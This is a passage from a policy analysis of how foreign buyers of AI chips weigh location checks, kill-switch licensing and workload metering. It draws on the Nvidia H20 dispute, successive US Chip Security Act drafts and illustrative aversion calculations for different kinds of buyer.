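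The episode also does not show how people react to a working feature. Nvidia denied that the H20 had one, and the regulator published no evidence that it did. A company considering a real location check could read the source code, ask who receives the data and negotiate over how long they keep it. With the H20, there was nothing to inspect, and because GPU firmware is closed-source, Nvidia could not easily prove that a back door was absent.

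### Whose aversion was it?

Chinese companies seem to have wanted Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's order for 300,000 H20s is fairly good evidence of this, because Nvidia was risking its own money on a sales forecast. Huang's remarks about demand are weaker evidence, because he was trying to keep the market open. The large companies' purchases in 2026 also suggest demand, and Beijing, not the buyers, was holding back the H200s in Hong Kong.

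The companies may still have been concerned about tracking or shutdown. Under the rule used earlier, a buyer chooses a chip when the buyer's aversion, *A*, is smaller than the chip's advantage over the best alternative, *S*. According to Reuters, Chinese chips had yet to match the H200's capabilities, so *S* was large. A company could therefore have been very worried about a kill switch and still have ordered the chip.

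Companies can also turn down American chips for reasons unrelated to security. Chinese firms had been reluctant to buy the RTX 6000D, an earlier export-compliant card, because it cost too much for its performance, according to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026). Nvidia later discontinued it, and its price in China reportedly doubled as computing power became scarcer. Geopolitechs noted that Chinese scepticism about the H20 increased after American officials publicly called it outdated.

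Beijing's motives were also mixed. It wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors, and a warning about foreign back doors helps with that whether or not the warning is sincere. The August 2025 guidance looks partly sincere because it was strongest for security work, where a back door would do the most damage. A government that cared only about helping domestic chipmakers would have had less reason to single out that work.

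The H200 policy of 2026 looks more like industrial policy. Officials let companies apply for H200s to train models but wanted them to prefer Chinese processors for inference. If espionage had been the main fear, officials probably would not have made an exception for training, which involves a developer's most valuable methods. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing wanted to ease a temporary bottleneck in training while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal. However, fear that the chips could be shut down could also explain the split, because a company can restart a training run later but loses customers immediately when its service stops.

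*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports another condition, that each company keep most of its American-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 H200s outside the mainland. Fear of tracking or shutdown is a weaker explanation for this condition, because Washington could trace or disable a chip in a Malaysian data centre at least as easily as one in China. If Beijing imposed it, reserving the home market for Chinese suppliers makes more sense as the motive, though the condition would also keep any back doors out of domestic networks.

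### The Reuters review of November 2026

Chinese documents also provide evidence of continuing demand. Reuters examined more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures, and found projects worth more than 23 billion yuan (over $3 billion) that relied on restricted Nvidia processors. The buyers included universities, regional computing centres and ventures backed by local governments, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026).

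The total includes buildings and power systems, and some of the projects were only plans, so it does not measure spending on chips. One site in Gansu province was due to have thousands of Nvidia chips installed by the end of the year, but Reuters could not tell whether they had arrived. AsiaOne also cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that Nvidia had 34% of Chinese AI-accelerator shipments in the first half of 2026, when Nvidia described itself as effectively shut out of the market. Neither the review nor that estimate shows how the restricted chips reached their users.

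Some chips certainly arrived through unofficial channels. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Reuters' sources described intermediaries and indirect routes, and that Huang acknowledged to congressional investigators that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. One could take this demand as proof that Chinese buyers don't really mind governance features, since they keep buying American chips after hearing that those chips can be tracked and switched off.

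However, smuggled or resold chips may carry no such features. The H100, H200 and H800 chips in the review belong to a generation that Nvidia sold without any licence lock. Nvidia's monitoring software works only if the operator installs it, which someone with a diverted chip is unlikely to do, so these chips are ungoverned in the sense used here. A high price for one shows that *W*₀, the value of the plain chip, is large. It cannot show how averse the buyer is to a feature, because that also depends on *W*₁, the value of the same chip with the feature.

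The unofficial price of a server with eight H200s in mainland China had risen to more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier. Scarcity is enough to explain the increase, so it doesn't show that buyers are paying to avoid such features. To detect aversion, we would need to see a company that could freely buy either a governed or an ungoverned H200 choose to pay more for the ungoverned one.

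Many of the buyers had no such choice. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan. The university does military research and has been on an American trade blacklist since 2001, and Washington would normally refuse a licence for that sale, with or without a location check. It is also a high-risk buyer, so its preferences would be a poor guide to those of a hospital or an ordinary cloud company.

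Still, the buyer was a military-linked university, the kind of institution at which the state security warning seemed to be aimed. It bought the chips for its management school, but its cybersecurity school also rented servers containing H200s. Either the university did not believe the rumours about back doors, or it needed the computing power enough to accept the risk.

### Suspicion before installation

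The case does support the claim that a chip can come under suspicion before anyone has installed a feature in it. Suppose a working feature would cost a buyer *C*, and the buyer thinks there is a probability *p* that an apparently plain chip already contains it. If *W* is what the buyer would pay for a chip known to be plain, it will offer only *W* − *pC* for the suspected chip, compared with *W* − *C* for one that openly has the feature. Its measured aversion is then

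*A* = (*W* − *pC*) − (*W* − *C*) = (1 − *p*)*C*

If *C* is $5,000 and *p* is 20%, the suspicion lowers the price of every plain chip by $1,000. It also lowers the measured aversion to $4,000, so the announced feature looks less unpopular than it is. A public debate about mandatory tracking could therefore reduce a chipmaker's sales even if the mandate never became law.

The other lesson is that governments can turn aversion into a purchasing rule. A company might have no objection to a chip but stand to lose $50 million of state contracts if it bought 1,000 of them. The rule would cost the company $50,000 per chip, so it would refuse a $30,000 chip even if Nvidia gave it away. Removing every feature the company might dislike would not change its decision, because only the government can lift the rule.

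## What does the dispute over the US Chip Security Act show about the order of resistance?

China's complaint about the H20 covered tracking and shutdown together, so it could not show which mattered more. The US Chip Security Act, which helped provoke the complaint, treats them separately. Its sponsors have rewritten the bill at least four times since May 2025, and their edits show which features they kept and which they gave up.

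### How the text changed

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the bill. The version published as *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips sent abroad. Commerce also had a year to study other mechanisms, including workload verification and ways to change how a chip functions if someone has acquired it illegally. If the Secretary of Commerce found one appropriate, the Secretary had to require it within another two years. Under this version, a foreign buyer could have expected a location check within months, and possibly a meter and some form of remote restriction within three years.

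The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft dated 15 July 2025, dropped both of the more intrusive ideas from the study list. It also narrowed one of the study's main aims from preventing, hindering and detecting unauthorised use of chips to detecting their diversion. It extended the deadline for location verification to a year and let companies satisfy the requirement through audits or certifications. Under a new clause, the Act did not direct Commerce to require anything that might hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means that a chip restricts itself when in a forbidden area. All these changes remained in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, which Huizenga (2025) drafted in late August.

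The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a further version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Huizenga's press release *UNANIMOUS*. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) notes that this version says Commerce "may" require enhanced mechanisms after studying them, where the original said "shall". Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, calculates that these mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment.

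The committee's text also replaced the requirement to verify a chip's location with a requirement to verify reliably whether the chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern", which includes any country under an American arms embargo. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), written in June for the House defence bill, keeps this wording and adds a preliminary study. Commerce would have 210 days to consult industry and other experts and report on which mechanisms are feasible and cost-effective. Its rules would have to follow the report's recommendations.

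| Text | Location | Shutdown | Workload verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | Commerce must require verification within 180 days | Commerce must study ways to change the function of illegally acquired chips, and require them if appropriate | Commerce must study it, and require it if appropriate |
| July and August 2025 drafts | Commerce must require verification within a year, but audits or certifications are enough | Gone from the study list; the Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing | Gone from the study list |
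| June 2026 amendment | Commerce must require proof against diversion within a year; a ping is one of four options | Same clause on kill switches and geofencing | No mention |

### What the June 2026 text requires

A ping-based check is one of four ways to comply with the June text. The others are periodic on-site audits or inventories, periodic attestations that every chip is accounted for, and any other mechanism that Commerce considers reliable enough. The attestations have to come from an American company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce trusts. Commerce decides which to require and may set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might therefore only have to provide a signed statement, while a local competitor has to accept pings.

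All four options give an outside party some information about where the chips are. The bill also lets Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, as has every version since May 2025. The sponsors still require disclosure but no longer require the chip itself to provide it. This may not be much of a concession to buyers, since an audit reveals more about a site than a location ping does.

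The clause on kill switches is weaker than a ban. It says that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require one, and a companion clause says that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to limit its other enforcement powers. If Commerce believed another law allowed it to demand a shutdown feature, the Act would not clearly stop it. A buyer who fears losing access therefore gets some political reassurance but little legal protection.

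Workload verification could return too. Commerce must still assess "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use of chips, and a meter could count as one. But nobody has to study meters specifically, and Commerce would be free to ignore a favourable assessment.

### Where the bill stands

On 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Its supporters want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that Senate leaders would include the Chip Security Act in a package of amendments to the Senate's version of the defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses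 Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to agree and that congressional leaders expected to release the defence package within days. Faisal describes the chip provision as a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the June text, though the final wording could still differ.

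Running the scheme would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would require about $12 million in federal spending through 2031, if Congress provided the money. That figure excludes what chipmakers would spend on compliance and what buyers would pay to avoid the scheme.

### The industry's case against a mandate

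In July 2025, seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to oppose the bill. They mainly argued that nobody had tested the technology at a global scale or against people trying to defeat it. They said a demonstration in a controlled setting reveals little about tracking tens of millions of chips and servers. They also warned that rushed security features could slow the chips down or create new vulnerabilities.

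Some of the associations' objections concerned customers more directly. Many data centres have an intermittent internet connection or none, often because their operators isolate them deliberately, and chips cannot answer a server's ping while they are offline. The associations also said that the proposal could undermine global trust in American technology. They did not explain how, but foreign customers might well see a legal mandate as a sign that the US government controls the chips they buy. China's reaction gives this concern some support, because Chinese officials responded to the bill long before anyone had to install anything.

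The associations called legal technology requirements a "tool of last resort". They wanted a feasibility review led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, instead of a mandate. The June 2026 text partly meets this demand with its preliminary study, though Commerce would lead it and the one-year deadline would remain. The option of an audit also addresses the point about isolated data centres.

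The letter does not mention kill switches, workload verification or the privacy of customers' sites. If buyers had been complaining loudly to chipmakers about any of these, the seven associations would have had a reason to pass the complaints on. But they may have left out privacy because a foreign company's wish to keep its data centres private would not impress a committee worried about smuggling. The omission is therefore only slight evidence that location privacy was not the customers' main worry.

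The Semiconductor Industry Association repeated the feasibility argument in its March 2026 statement. In its August 2025 statement, Nvidia objected to back doors and kill switches but not to optional monitoring. Together, the statements oppose mandates and shutdown more clearly than they oppose revealing a chip's location.

Supporters of the bill have answered some of these concerns. The CAIS Action Fund argues that ping software could not slow or disable a chip. That addresses the fear of shutdown, as long as nobody later links the ping to a licence, but it doesn't reassure a customer who distrusts whoever receives the location. GeoComply is confident that the technology is ready, but it could gain business from a mandate, so its view deserves as much caution as the chipmakers' doubts.

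Other critics consider the bill too weak. Rehman objects that it requires only "periodic" inspections, and argues that they should be random or at very short notice so that owners cannot hide anything first. This matters because smugglers may prepare for inspections, as one did by installing 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors. But surprise visits are also more disruptive for law-abiding operators, especially those whose tenants expect strict control over who enters the building. More effective audits could therefore make pings more attractive to buyers.

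### Foster's account of what Nvidia said

Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises an interview in which Foster told MIT Technology Review about his private discussions with Nvidia. When technical safeguards came up, he recalled, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this".

Foster is the only source for this, and he wants the bill to pass. But his account became more plausible 18 days after the interview appeared, when Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds abroad to use Fleet Intelligence. If Nvidia can demand location reports from those customers, it can evidently produce some kind of location report. A check that resists a determined smuggler is harder to provide, and Foster's recollection is not enough to show whether Nvidia can do it.

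The Semiconductor Industry Association could also have been sincere. It represents many companies, and a requirement that Nvidia could meet with a software update might be much harder for a smaller chip designer to meet.

If Nvidia thought the measures were feasible, it must have had another reason for not adopting them earlier. It may have wanted to avoid the cost of running servers and investigating missing chips, or the legal responsibility that comes with knowing where every chip is. It may have feared losing sales to buyers whose chips end up in China. Or its law-abiding customers may have objected. Only aversion among law-abiding customers matters for keeping low-risk buyers on governed chips.

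Foster said he did not ask Nvidia's representatives why it was not adopting tracking tools voluntarily. Their answer might have been the best available evidence of what customers had told the company. In October, when MIT Technology Review asked whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, Nvidia did not answer directly and said that diversion was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had. That bears on whether tracking is necessary, but not on what customers would accept.

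Foster also intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A chip could not connect until its licence had been verified as valid. This looks much more like licensing, as this reference uses the term, than anything in the Chip Security Act. However, Foster has not published a text, and a check on connection might work differently from a licence that expires offline.

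One cosponsor's plan makes the clause on kill switches less reassuring to buyers. A neocloud could accept a location check in 2027 because the law did not require a shutdown feature, then face a proposal for one the same year. The plan is a long way from becoming law, but the neocloud would probably keep its chips for several years and has to consider what Congress might do in that time.

### A voluntary feature and a compulsory one

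A buyer can like a feature and still dislike being forced to have it. Let *F* be the buyer's aversion to a feature that it may switch off at any time, and let *M* be the additional aversion when the law forbids switching it off. The aversion to the compulsory feature is then

*A* = *F* + *M*

Suppose a neocloud would accept an optional location check for a discount of $200 per chip, but would want $1,000 if the check were compulsory. Then *F* is $200 and *M* is $800. A chipmaker could truthfully tell Congress that the mandate would cost it $1,000 per chip with this customer, and a legislator could wrongly conclude that the customer cares a lot about keeping its location private.

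There are two good reasons to expect *M* to be positive. A buyer that can uninstall the software can do so if the seller starts collecting more data or suffers a breach, but under a mandate it has to wait for the government to act. An optional check also helps a neocloud stand out. If only a third of the neoclouds in a country prove where their chips are, those companies may look safer to regulators and tenants, but they lose that advantage once every neocloud has to do the same.

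A mandate can also make a feature more acceptable. Competitors that buy the same American chips must accept the same kind of rules, unless Commerce treats them differently. The June text requires public consultation before the final rule and requires Commerce to consider countries' data privacy and data localisation laws. If the final rule requires companies to report failed checks, it must first allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Nvidia's own requirement for neoclouds has no such published terms. A cautious buyer might therefore prefer a public rule with known limits to a private one that Nvidia can change, in which case *M* would be negative.

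The law might also lead to looser export controls, which a chipmaker cannot offer. Commerce's first report must include any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips with security mechanisms. Looser controls could be worth far more to a Malaysian neocloud than the privacy it gives up. But Commerce only has to make recommendations, so the neocloud would have to accept the mechanism without knowing whether the controls would be relaxed.

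The Act could soon add a legal obligation to Nvidia's own requirement, letting researchers compare neoclouds' reactions to the two. If neoclouds accepted Nvidia's requirement calmly but looked for other suppliers once the law applied, their objection would probably be to the US government's role. If they resisted Nvidia's requirement just as strongly, the objection would more likely be to the disclosure or to having no choice. The comparison would work only if the data collected stayed roughly the same.

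### What the edits reveal about buyers

The successive drafts only weakly suggest that location checks are easier to defend than shutdown or workload verification. Legislators weigh how useful a feature is for their purpose, in this case catching smugglers, as well as how much resistance it meets.

A sponsor may drop the feature that people resist less if it is also less useful. For example, suppose a sponsor scores usefulness and resistance on the same scale and keeps only features whose usefulness is greater. Location verification, with 10 for usefulness and 6 for resistance, would stay, while workload verification, with 2 and 3, would be dropped. Something like this may have happened in July 2025, when the drafters removed workload verification from the study list and narrowed the study's aim to detecting diversion. A chip's workload is weak evidence of which country it is in, so the drafters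 might have removed workload verification even if nobody had objected to it.

The clause on kill switches is better evidence. It removes no power that the Act would clearly have given Commerce, so it mainly serves to reassure people. The drafters must have expected somebody to worry enough about shutdown to need reassurance, and they wrote no similar clause about meters. They had written the kill-switch clause by 15 July, more than two weeks before China summoned Nvidia, so it cannot have been a response to the summons. It is unclear from the text whether they meant to reassure chipmakers, foreign governments or ordinary buyers.

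The drafters listed pings as an acceptable mechanism, but the clause groups geofencing, which also checks a location, with kill switches. They evidently thought a location check became much harder to defend once it could interfere with the chip. This supports ranking the risk of losing access above the disclosure of a site in the order of resistance.

Many of the other concessions benefit sellers. The June text does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, impose obligations on contract chip factories, or cover chips designed for uses outside data centres. These limits save chipmakers money but do not affect a foreign neocloud's privacy. The longer deadlines, which Rehman assumes resulted from pressure by the Semiconductor Industry Association, also help the companies that have to build the mechanisms.

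The exemption for chips inside the United States protects buyers there from tracking. It also makes the bill somewhat less useful, because a smuggler can buy chips from an American owner and ship them abroad. The sponsors may have expected American companies to resist tracking, or they may have thought that an export law should apply only to exports. American companies can also lobby Congress much more easily than Malaysian companies can, so the exemption does not prove that American companies object more strongly to tracking.

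The drafts contain one provision about customers turning to other suppliers. Under the June text, Commerce must assess every year how competitive foreign chips are. It may waive the Act's requirements only if it finds that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other export powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. Commerce would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice, with a detailed quantitative analysis.

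The sponsors recognised that *S*, the advantage of American chips over ungoverned alternatives, could shrink until buyers' aversion started to reduce sales. The waiver lets Commerce drop any of the requirements, so it could keep audits and abandon pings if pings were driving buyers away. To choose well, Commerce would need to know how much buyers dislike each mechanism, but the annual assessment only has to cover how competitive the foreign chips are.

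## Is the order of resistance the same for every buyer?

Buyers would probably rank the three features differently. A cloud company in Abu Dhabi might welcome a location check that got its chips delivered sooner, while an intelligence agency might refuse to buy any chip that could reveal its location.

### Four parts of a buyer's aversion

A buyer's aversion to a feature can be split into four parts:

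*A* = *D* + *L* + *R* − *B*

*D* is the buyer's expected loss from disclosure of its sites or its work to an outsider. *L* is the expected loss from lost access, or the chance that the chips stop multiplied by the resulting loss. *R* is the running burden, including staff time, inspections and slower chips. *B* is the benefit, such as faster export approval or a proof of location that tenants will pay for.

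The table applies this to five kinds of buyer. All the figures are assumptions chosen to show how the order can change. They are percentages of the price of a $30,000 chip over four years, for a case in which a US agency receives the reports and issues the licences. The brackets show *D* + *L* + *R* − *B*.

| Buyer | Location | Licensing | Metering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocloud in a country where exports need a licence | −2 (1 + 1 + 1 − 5) | 8 (1 + 9 + 1 − 3) | 4 (5 + 1 + 1 − 3) |
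| AI model developer with 1,000 chips | 1 (1 + 0 + 1 − 1) | 6 (1 + 5 + 1 − 1) | 12 (11 + 1 + 1 − 1) |
| Secret government site | 15 (11 + 1 + 3 − 0) | 10 (1 + 7 + 2 − 0) | 8 (5 + 1 + 2 − 0) |
| Foreign government seeking independence from US suppliers | 6 (3 + 2 + 1 − 0) | 20 (1 + 18 + 1 − 0) | 9 (6 + 2 + 1 − 0) |
| University with 64 chips | 2 (0 + 0 + 3 − 1) | 5 (0 + 2 + 4 − 1) | 3 (1 + 0 + 3 − 1) |

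Some buyers have a small *L* even for location checks and meters, because they may fear that the agency will later make the chip's operation depend on those checks and meters.

### The neocloud

Faster export approval accounts for 3 points of the neocloud's benefit from each feature. That is 3% of the chip's price, or about two months' profit for the chip in the earlier example, which earned $0.64 an hour after all costs, or about $15 a day. The location check brings another 2 points from tenants who want proof that their computing happens in a particular country. Without faster approval, aversion to the location check would rise from −2 to 1, but the order would stay the same because the other two features would also lose 3 points of benefit.

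The order of licensing and metering is less certain. In the earlier lapse calculation, an *L* of 9 points corresponds to a chance of about 3% a year that the issuer permanently refuses to renew the licences. If the neocloud thought the chance was 1.5%, *L* would be about 4 points and licensing would fall to about 3, just below metering.

Metering could even become the feature a neocloud resists least. BIS also worries about Chinese companies renting chips remotely, and a location check cannot detect those rentals. If BIS approved sales faster only for neoclouds that reported how their chips were used, and this saved them more than six months' wait, worth 10 points, their aversion to metering would be −3, compared with 1 for a location check.

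G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has offered something like this. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that in October 2025 G42 was relying on its security measures to win licences for advanced Nvidia chips. Washington had approved exports to American companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but G42's licences were still held up. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* later announced that G42 and the Saudi company Humain could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called for the department to publish these requirements.

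In February 2026, G42 announced a plan to verify the location and physical control of its American chips and to track their use down to individual tokens. The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026) describes the plan as an effort to reassure Washington. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says G42 is piloting a system that gives American partners a real-time view of the chips, and quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, calling it voluntary. In April, the State Department said more cautiously that G42 and its partners were "exploring" the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

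G42's announcement covers location, use and access, but doesn't include a licence that could stop the chips from working. This fits the assumed order for a neocloud, though the US government may never have asked for such a licence. G42 made the offer while it depended on American approvals, so the offer shows only that it valued those approvals more than it disliked the controls it offered.

It is also unclear how much G42's monitoring helped it gain access to chips. In July 2026 BIS let G42 and its affiliate Core42 receive advanced chips without an export licence. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), this permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and the companies will have to apply again if they have not become American companies by then. BIS gave eight American companies, including Microsoft and Oracle,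 the same access without an expiry date. BIS justified the rule by citing the US-UAE military and commercial partnership and the UAE's export controls, and did not mention G42's monitoring.

Still, BIS considers the compliance capabilities of other companies in the UAE that apply for this access, and the rule calls for a decision within 30 days. A smaller neocloud could reasonably hope that a location check would help its application, but could not count on it.

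### The model developer

A developer's large data centres are hard to hide from neighbours and power companies, so outsiders would learn little from a location check. A detailed meter, however, might reveal the developer's training methods. The assumed disclosure cost of 11% is $3,300 per chip, or $825 a year. For 1,000 chips, that equals the expected loss from a 1.65% chance each year of losing a secret worth $50 million.

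The order depends heavily on the size of the fleet. If the developer had 2,200 chips and the same secret at the same risk, the disclosure cost would fall to 5 points per chip, and metering would tie with licensing at 6 points. With 10,000 chips, metering would fall to about 2 points, and the developer would resist licensing most.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include companies that build AI models, has expressed a similar preference. Its representative Mike Flynn wrote in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that companies have valid commercial reasons to verify locations, though he opposed a government mandate. He thought the possibility of compulsory "workload verification methods" in the version of the bill then before the House committee would worsen customers' worries about privacy and security. But he was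 lobbying against the bill, and he was describing the worries of customers abroad, not American developers' worries about their trade secrets.

### The secret site

An intelligence agency may need to keep the location of its chips secret, because an adversary who learned which building held them could spy on it, cut its power or attack it. The agency may also keep its chips off the internet, so verifying their location would require it to open a connection for pings or admit inspectors. TechNet, another industry group, raises this problem in arguing against the Chip Security Act.

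Offline licensing would be easier to combine with secrecy because a courier could bring the licences, but the agency would still depend on a foreign issuer during a crisis, when it might need the chips most. The assumed figure for metering is lowest because the meter in this example releases only a total, which an official carries out of the building.

If the meter instead recorded activity in detail, its disclosure score might rise from 5 to 13 points, bringing metering's total to 16, just above location verification's. At a military research campus whose address is public but whose work is secret, the disclosure score for location verification might fall from 11 points to 1, making it the least resisted feature, with a total of 5.

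Intelligence agencies rarely explain their purchases. *Trump's AI Kill Switch Rankles G7 Summit* reports that France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, cancelled an AI contract with the American company Palantir in favour of the French supplier ChapsVision. The article treats this as a sign that governments are moving away from American AI. The agency did switch suppliers, but for software rather than chips, and the switch alone doesn't show whether the agency feared disclosure or a cut-off.

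### Governments that want to depend less on the United States

Governments have said much more than companies about dependence on American technology. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments from Europe to the Gulf and Southeast Asia are spending heavily to reduce their dependence on a few foreign AI providers.

Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, separates two fears that governments often express together: that Washington will cut off a service through sanctions or export controls, and that it will make an American company hand over data. These correspond roughly to *L* and *D*. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, has mentioned both. She said of the Commission's June 2026 proposals, "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch" (The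 Next Web, *Europe wants to make sure no one has a kill switch over its technology*). She has also criticised the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would turn these fears into purchasing conditions. It sets four levels of assurance for cloud companies that serve the public sector, which Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes:

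- At level 1, the infrastructure and customer data must be in the EU.
- At level 2, a foreign-controlled provider must also ensure that its service continues, prevent foreign access to customer data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions or trade controls.
- At level 3, the provider must be European-owned and controlled, unless the Commission recognises its home country as meeting certain conditions. One is that the country cannot force providers to disrupt their service.
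- Level 4 has no such exception, and the provider must also keep effective control of all its software.

The proposal does not mention governed chips, but it suggests how European officials might react to them. A location check could help a provider prove that it met level 1. A detailed meter that reported to Washington might conflict with level 2's protection of customer data, and a licence that a US agency could refuse to renew would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for continuity. This suggests the same order as in the table, with the least resistance to location checks, more to metering and the most to licensing.

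However, Chavez points out that even a European-owned cloud service may run on American chips. The proposal does little to discourage this, because European-made hardware is only one of several criteria that together could count for at most 15 of 120 points in a public tender. A bidder with American chips could easily still win. European governments evidently want protection from a cut-off, but they don't seem ready to give up American hardware to get it.

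CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* draws a comparison with defence. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from or reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because its embedded software might give the United States control over it. Rising costs also contributed, so the case doesn't show how much the concern about control mattered by itself.

The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 made a cut-off seem more likely. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, says the order increased Europe's desire for independence. But allied leaders also reportedly discussed a channel that would restore access for trusted partners, and Chavez takes this as a sign that they may want more reliable access rather than a complete break.

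The UAE has chosen to depend on American chips, and its ambassador in Washington says it is "not hedging". But in March 2026 its officials told the Americans that they wanted closer alignment "while preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making", according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026). Washington has called its promise of continued chip supplies "ironclad", though Chavez notes that it is not law.

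The table assumes that a foreign government sees the same chance of refusal as the neocloud but would lose twice as much per chip, because public services would stop. This gives an *L* of 18 points for licensing. If the government thought the chance of permanent refusal was only 0.5% a year, *L* would be about 3 points and the total for licensing would fall to 5. Metering would then be the most resisted feature, at 7 or more. Chavez proposes rules that could lower the expected loss, including a short list of reasons for a cut-off, advance notice and continued service for essential uses such as health care.

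### Universities and the monitoring of exported chips

A university has few chips to spread its paperwork across. In the table, the running burden of a location check for a university is 3% of the chip price. For 64 chips, that comes to $57,600 over four years, or $14,400 a year, which might pay for part of an administrator's time. A neocloud with 10,000 chips could spread the same total at less than $6 per chip. Academic researchers often publish their methods, so a meter may reveal little that they want to hide, though this is less true of a laboratory working on contract for a company.

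Location leads metering by only 1 point here. If the university had to host regular inspections instead of installing software, the running burden of the location check might double to 6 points, and location would tie with licensing at 5.

Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) is one of the few analyses to consider research institutions. Yao Xu and Li Chenyao examine a BIS draft rule that leaked in early March 2026 and that the government withdrew by 13 March. The draft had three tiers:

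- Buyers of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent, could have used an exemption. Yao and Li think it would have come with strict conditions, perhaps including monitoring throughout the chips' lives.
- Larger buyers would have needed approval and, on Yao and Li's reading, would have had to disclose the purpose of the data centre, their customers and even the architecture of their models.
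- For projects with more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would also have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI.

Yao and Li argue that if the exemption required monitoring, American regulators could trace where a research institution in Europe or Asia keeps its chips and whether they are running. An institution could lose the exemption if its chips moved or served an unauthorised purpose. It would face all three burdens, because it would disclose its site and activity and risk its access to future chips.

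Their example of a larger buyer is Nscale, a British neocloud that planned to supply Microsoft with computing from 200,000 GB300s. They argue that a company like this would be unlikely to get chips if it refused to disclose its customers, but might lose those customers' trust if it agreed. They also warn that data centres abroad could become American "enclaves".

This is a Chinese university's interpretation of a leaked draft, and Yao and Li infer the lifetime monitoring partly from the Chip Security Act, so it is not evidence that any university has objected. But it shows why a small buyer might resist a mild feature. All of the buyer's chips could be monitored for as long as it owns them, in return for an exemption it could lose.

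### Who operates the feature?

A feature's acceptability can depend heavily on who runs it. The next table shows the foreign government's figures under four different operators. These figures are also assumptions, expressed as a percentage of the chip price.

| Operator | Location | Licensing | Metering |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agency | 6 | 20 | 9 |
| American chipmaker | 5 | 17 | 8 |
| Third party certified by the US agency | 4 | 14 | 6 |
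| The buyer's own government | −1 | 2 | 1 |

With these figures, the operator matters slightly more than the feature. Moving the licences from the US agency to the buyer's own government lowers aversion by 18 points, while keeping the US agency but replacing licensing with a location check lowers it by 14.

The chipmaker's figures are close to the agency's because an American company must obey American orders. Chavez gives the example of Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email after the United States sanctioned him. A chipmaker can reduce the fear of hidden data collection by publishing the source code of the program customers install, as Nvidia promised to do while developing its monitoring service, but this would not protect a customer from sanctions.

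The certified third party that CSET recommends might appeal more to a neocloud than to a foreign government. A neocloud competes with Nvidia's own cloud service, so it has a reason to prefer a third party to Nvidia. A foreign government might still object, because the US agency that certifies the third party could withdraw the certification.

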